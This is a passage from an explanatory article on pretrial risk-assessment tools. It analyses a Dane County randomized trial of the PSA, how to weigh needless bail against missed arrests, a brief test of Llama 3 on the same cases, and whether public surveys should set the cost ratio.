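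Nobody can identify the individual false positives, but the random assignment lets researchers work out whether their number changed. Suppose each half of the trial contains 750 people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 600 of them without the scores and 580 with the scores, the scores added 20 false positives.

The scores did not change either kind of error by a statistically significant amount, so these data give a court no clear reason to provide them, however it weighs the two kinds of error. The judge set cash bail in 25% of cases without the PSA and 26% with it, although the PSA recommended cash bail in 36%. The judge went against the PSA less often after seeing it, in 24% of cases instead of 30%.

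The weight matters more when comparing the judge's decisions with automatically following the PSA's recommendations. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the scores, following the PSA would have meant cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released on a signature bond, and release for 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. If a quarter of the 195 had a new arrest, which is the overall rate in the trial, following the PSA would have added 146 false positives and removed 49 false negatives in that group.

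The effect on the other 89 is unknown. If none of them would have been arrested, the PSA would also have spared 89 people needless bail, and following it would be better at any cost ratio above about 1.2. If all of them would have been arrested, following the PSA would have added 89 false negatives, and the judge's decisions would be better at every ratio. A court that puts a high weight on missed arrests therefore cannot tell whether to prefer the PSA or the judge.

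Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this formally, varying the weight from 0.01 to 100. Their weight is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative, the inverse of the cost ratio, so the table converts their results to cost ratios. Its row on new arrests comes from the final version of their paper, published in 2025.

| Outcome | Share of cases | The judge alone is clearly better at cost ratios up to | Above that |
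|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 0.61 | Unclear |
| New arrest | 25% | 0.56 | Unclear |
| New violent arrest | 5% | 2.9 | Unclear |

Following the PSA automatically was not clearly better at any weight they tried. They conclude that the judge is preferable when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative, or worse. That is accurate for violent arrests, but for the other two outcomes a false positive has to be at least 1.6 or 1.8 times as bad. For new arrests, the trial doesn't show whether the judge or the PSA is better if a court considers the two errors equal, or a new arrest somewhat worse. The result for violent arrests covers more of the ratios people have proposed. The judge is preferable at a ratio of 2, but the result is inconclusive at Philadelphia's original ratio of 10.

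For new arrests, the results for non-white and male defendants resembled the overall results, but those for white and female defendants were unclear at every weight. Following the PSA added especially many false positives among non-white defendants.

The PSA's harshness in this comparison may come from the local policy rather than the scores. The recommendation combines the scores with a county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, so a county could change the recommendation without changing how the PSA assigns points. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the same trial to search for new scoring and recommendation rules that would raise expected utility, the expected total value of the outcomes. This requires deciding how bad each outcome is.

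Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for rules on when a judge should see the PSA and when a judge should follow it. For new arrests, both rules selected only people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. Showing the PSA only in those cases would lower the share of wrong decisions by one percentage point, compared with never showing it. Because this measure treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, a court that weighs them differently might choose different cases.

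They also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs, and it produced many more false positives than the judge. Their prompt told the model to consider whether the risk of needless incarceration or of misconduct was "too high", without defining either, so the weight depended on the model. Newer models might do better, but a prompt like this would still leave the weight unstated.

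The error measured in the Dane County trial is needless cash bail, which does less harm on average than needless detention because some people pay and go home. That supports using a higher cost ratio here than the jail survey suggests. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned the Dane County cases to several simulated judges and showed that the design of such a trial can shift the estimated average effect on decisions. The small effect in Dane County may therefore not carry over to a court that shows judges the scores differently.

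### Whether public opinion should set the ratio

The paper reporting the survey of 575 Americans suggests that public opinion could help find the ideal ratio. Scurich and Krauss studied public views of pretrial algorithms and concluded in 2020 that taking account of those views may make California's pretrial process and its algorithms more legitimate, according to Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*. There is a good case for using public opinion, because officials get blamed for bad releases but seldom for needless detentions, and the public would not be choosing a ratio to protect their own careers.

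But the public's answer depends on whether people are thinking about preventing an error or correcting it. In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people thought it more important to prevent criminals from escaping justice than to correct the mistake afterwards, but more important to correct wrongful convictions than to prevent them. A person choosing a ratio for a new tool is thinking about prevention, which probably raises the weight on false negatives. The same person might choose differently when reviewing the case of someone jailed unnecessarily. In pretrial detention, such cases rarely come up for review because nobody can identify which detainees were false positives.

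Two people with the same values may also choose different ratios only because one is better with numbers. A survey could reduce this problem by offering whole outcomes instead of ratios. In the invented county, for example, it could ask whether people prefer 400 needless flags and 500 missed arrests, or 1,100 needless flags and 200 missed arrests. Anyone who picks the second treats a missed arrest as at least 2.3 times as bad as a needless flag. Unlike a preferred number of false positives per false negative, that ratio can be used directly in the cut-off rule.

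The hardest question is whose answers should count. People who expect never to be arrested can choose a high cost ratio without bearing the consequences, and those who bear the false positives are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. Stevenson and Mayson address this by asking every respondent to imagine being both the detainee and the victim, which they compare to John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. Respondents may have misjudged experiences they never had, although it is somewhat reassuring that people with experience of jail or crime gave similar answers. The median also doesn't reflect the minority who would suffer much more than average in jail, such as a single parent who would lose custody of a child.

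An agency could therefore use such surveys as evidence of how much harm each error does, and leave the choice of ratio to a body that is legally bound and accountable for the result. That body would not always need the public to agree on a ratio. In Dane County, people should prefer the judge's decisions to the PSA's whether they think a missed violent arrest is as bad as a needless bail order or twice as bad.
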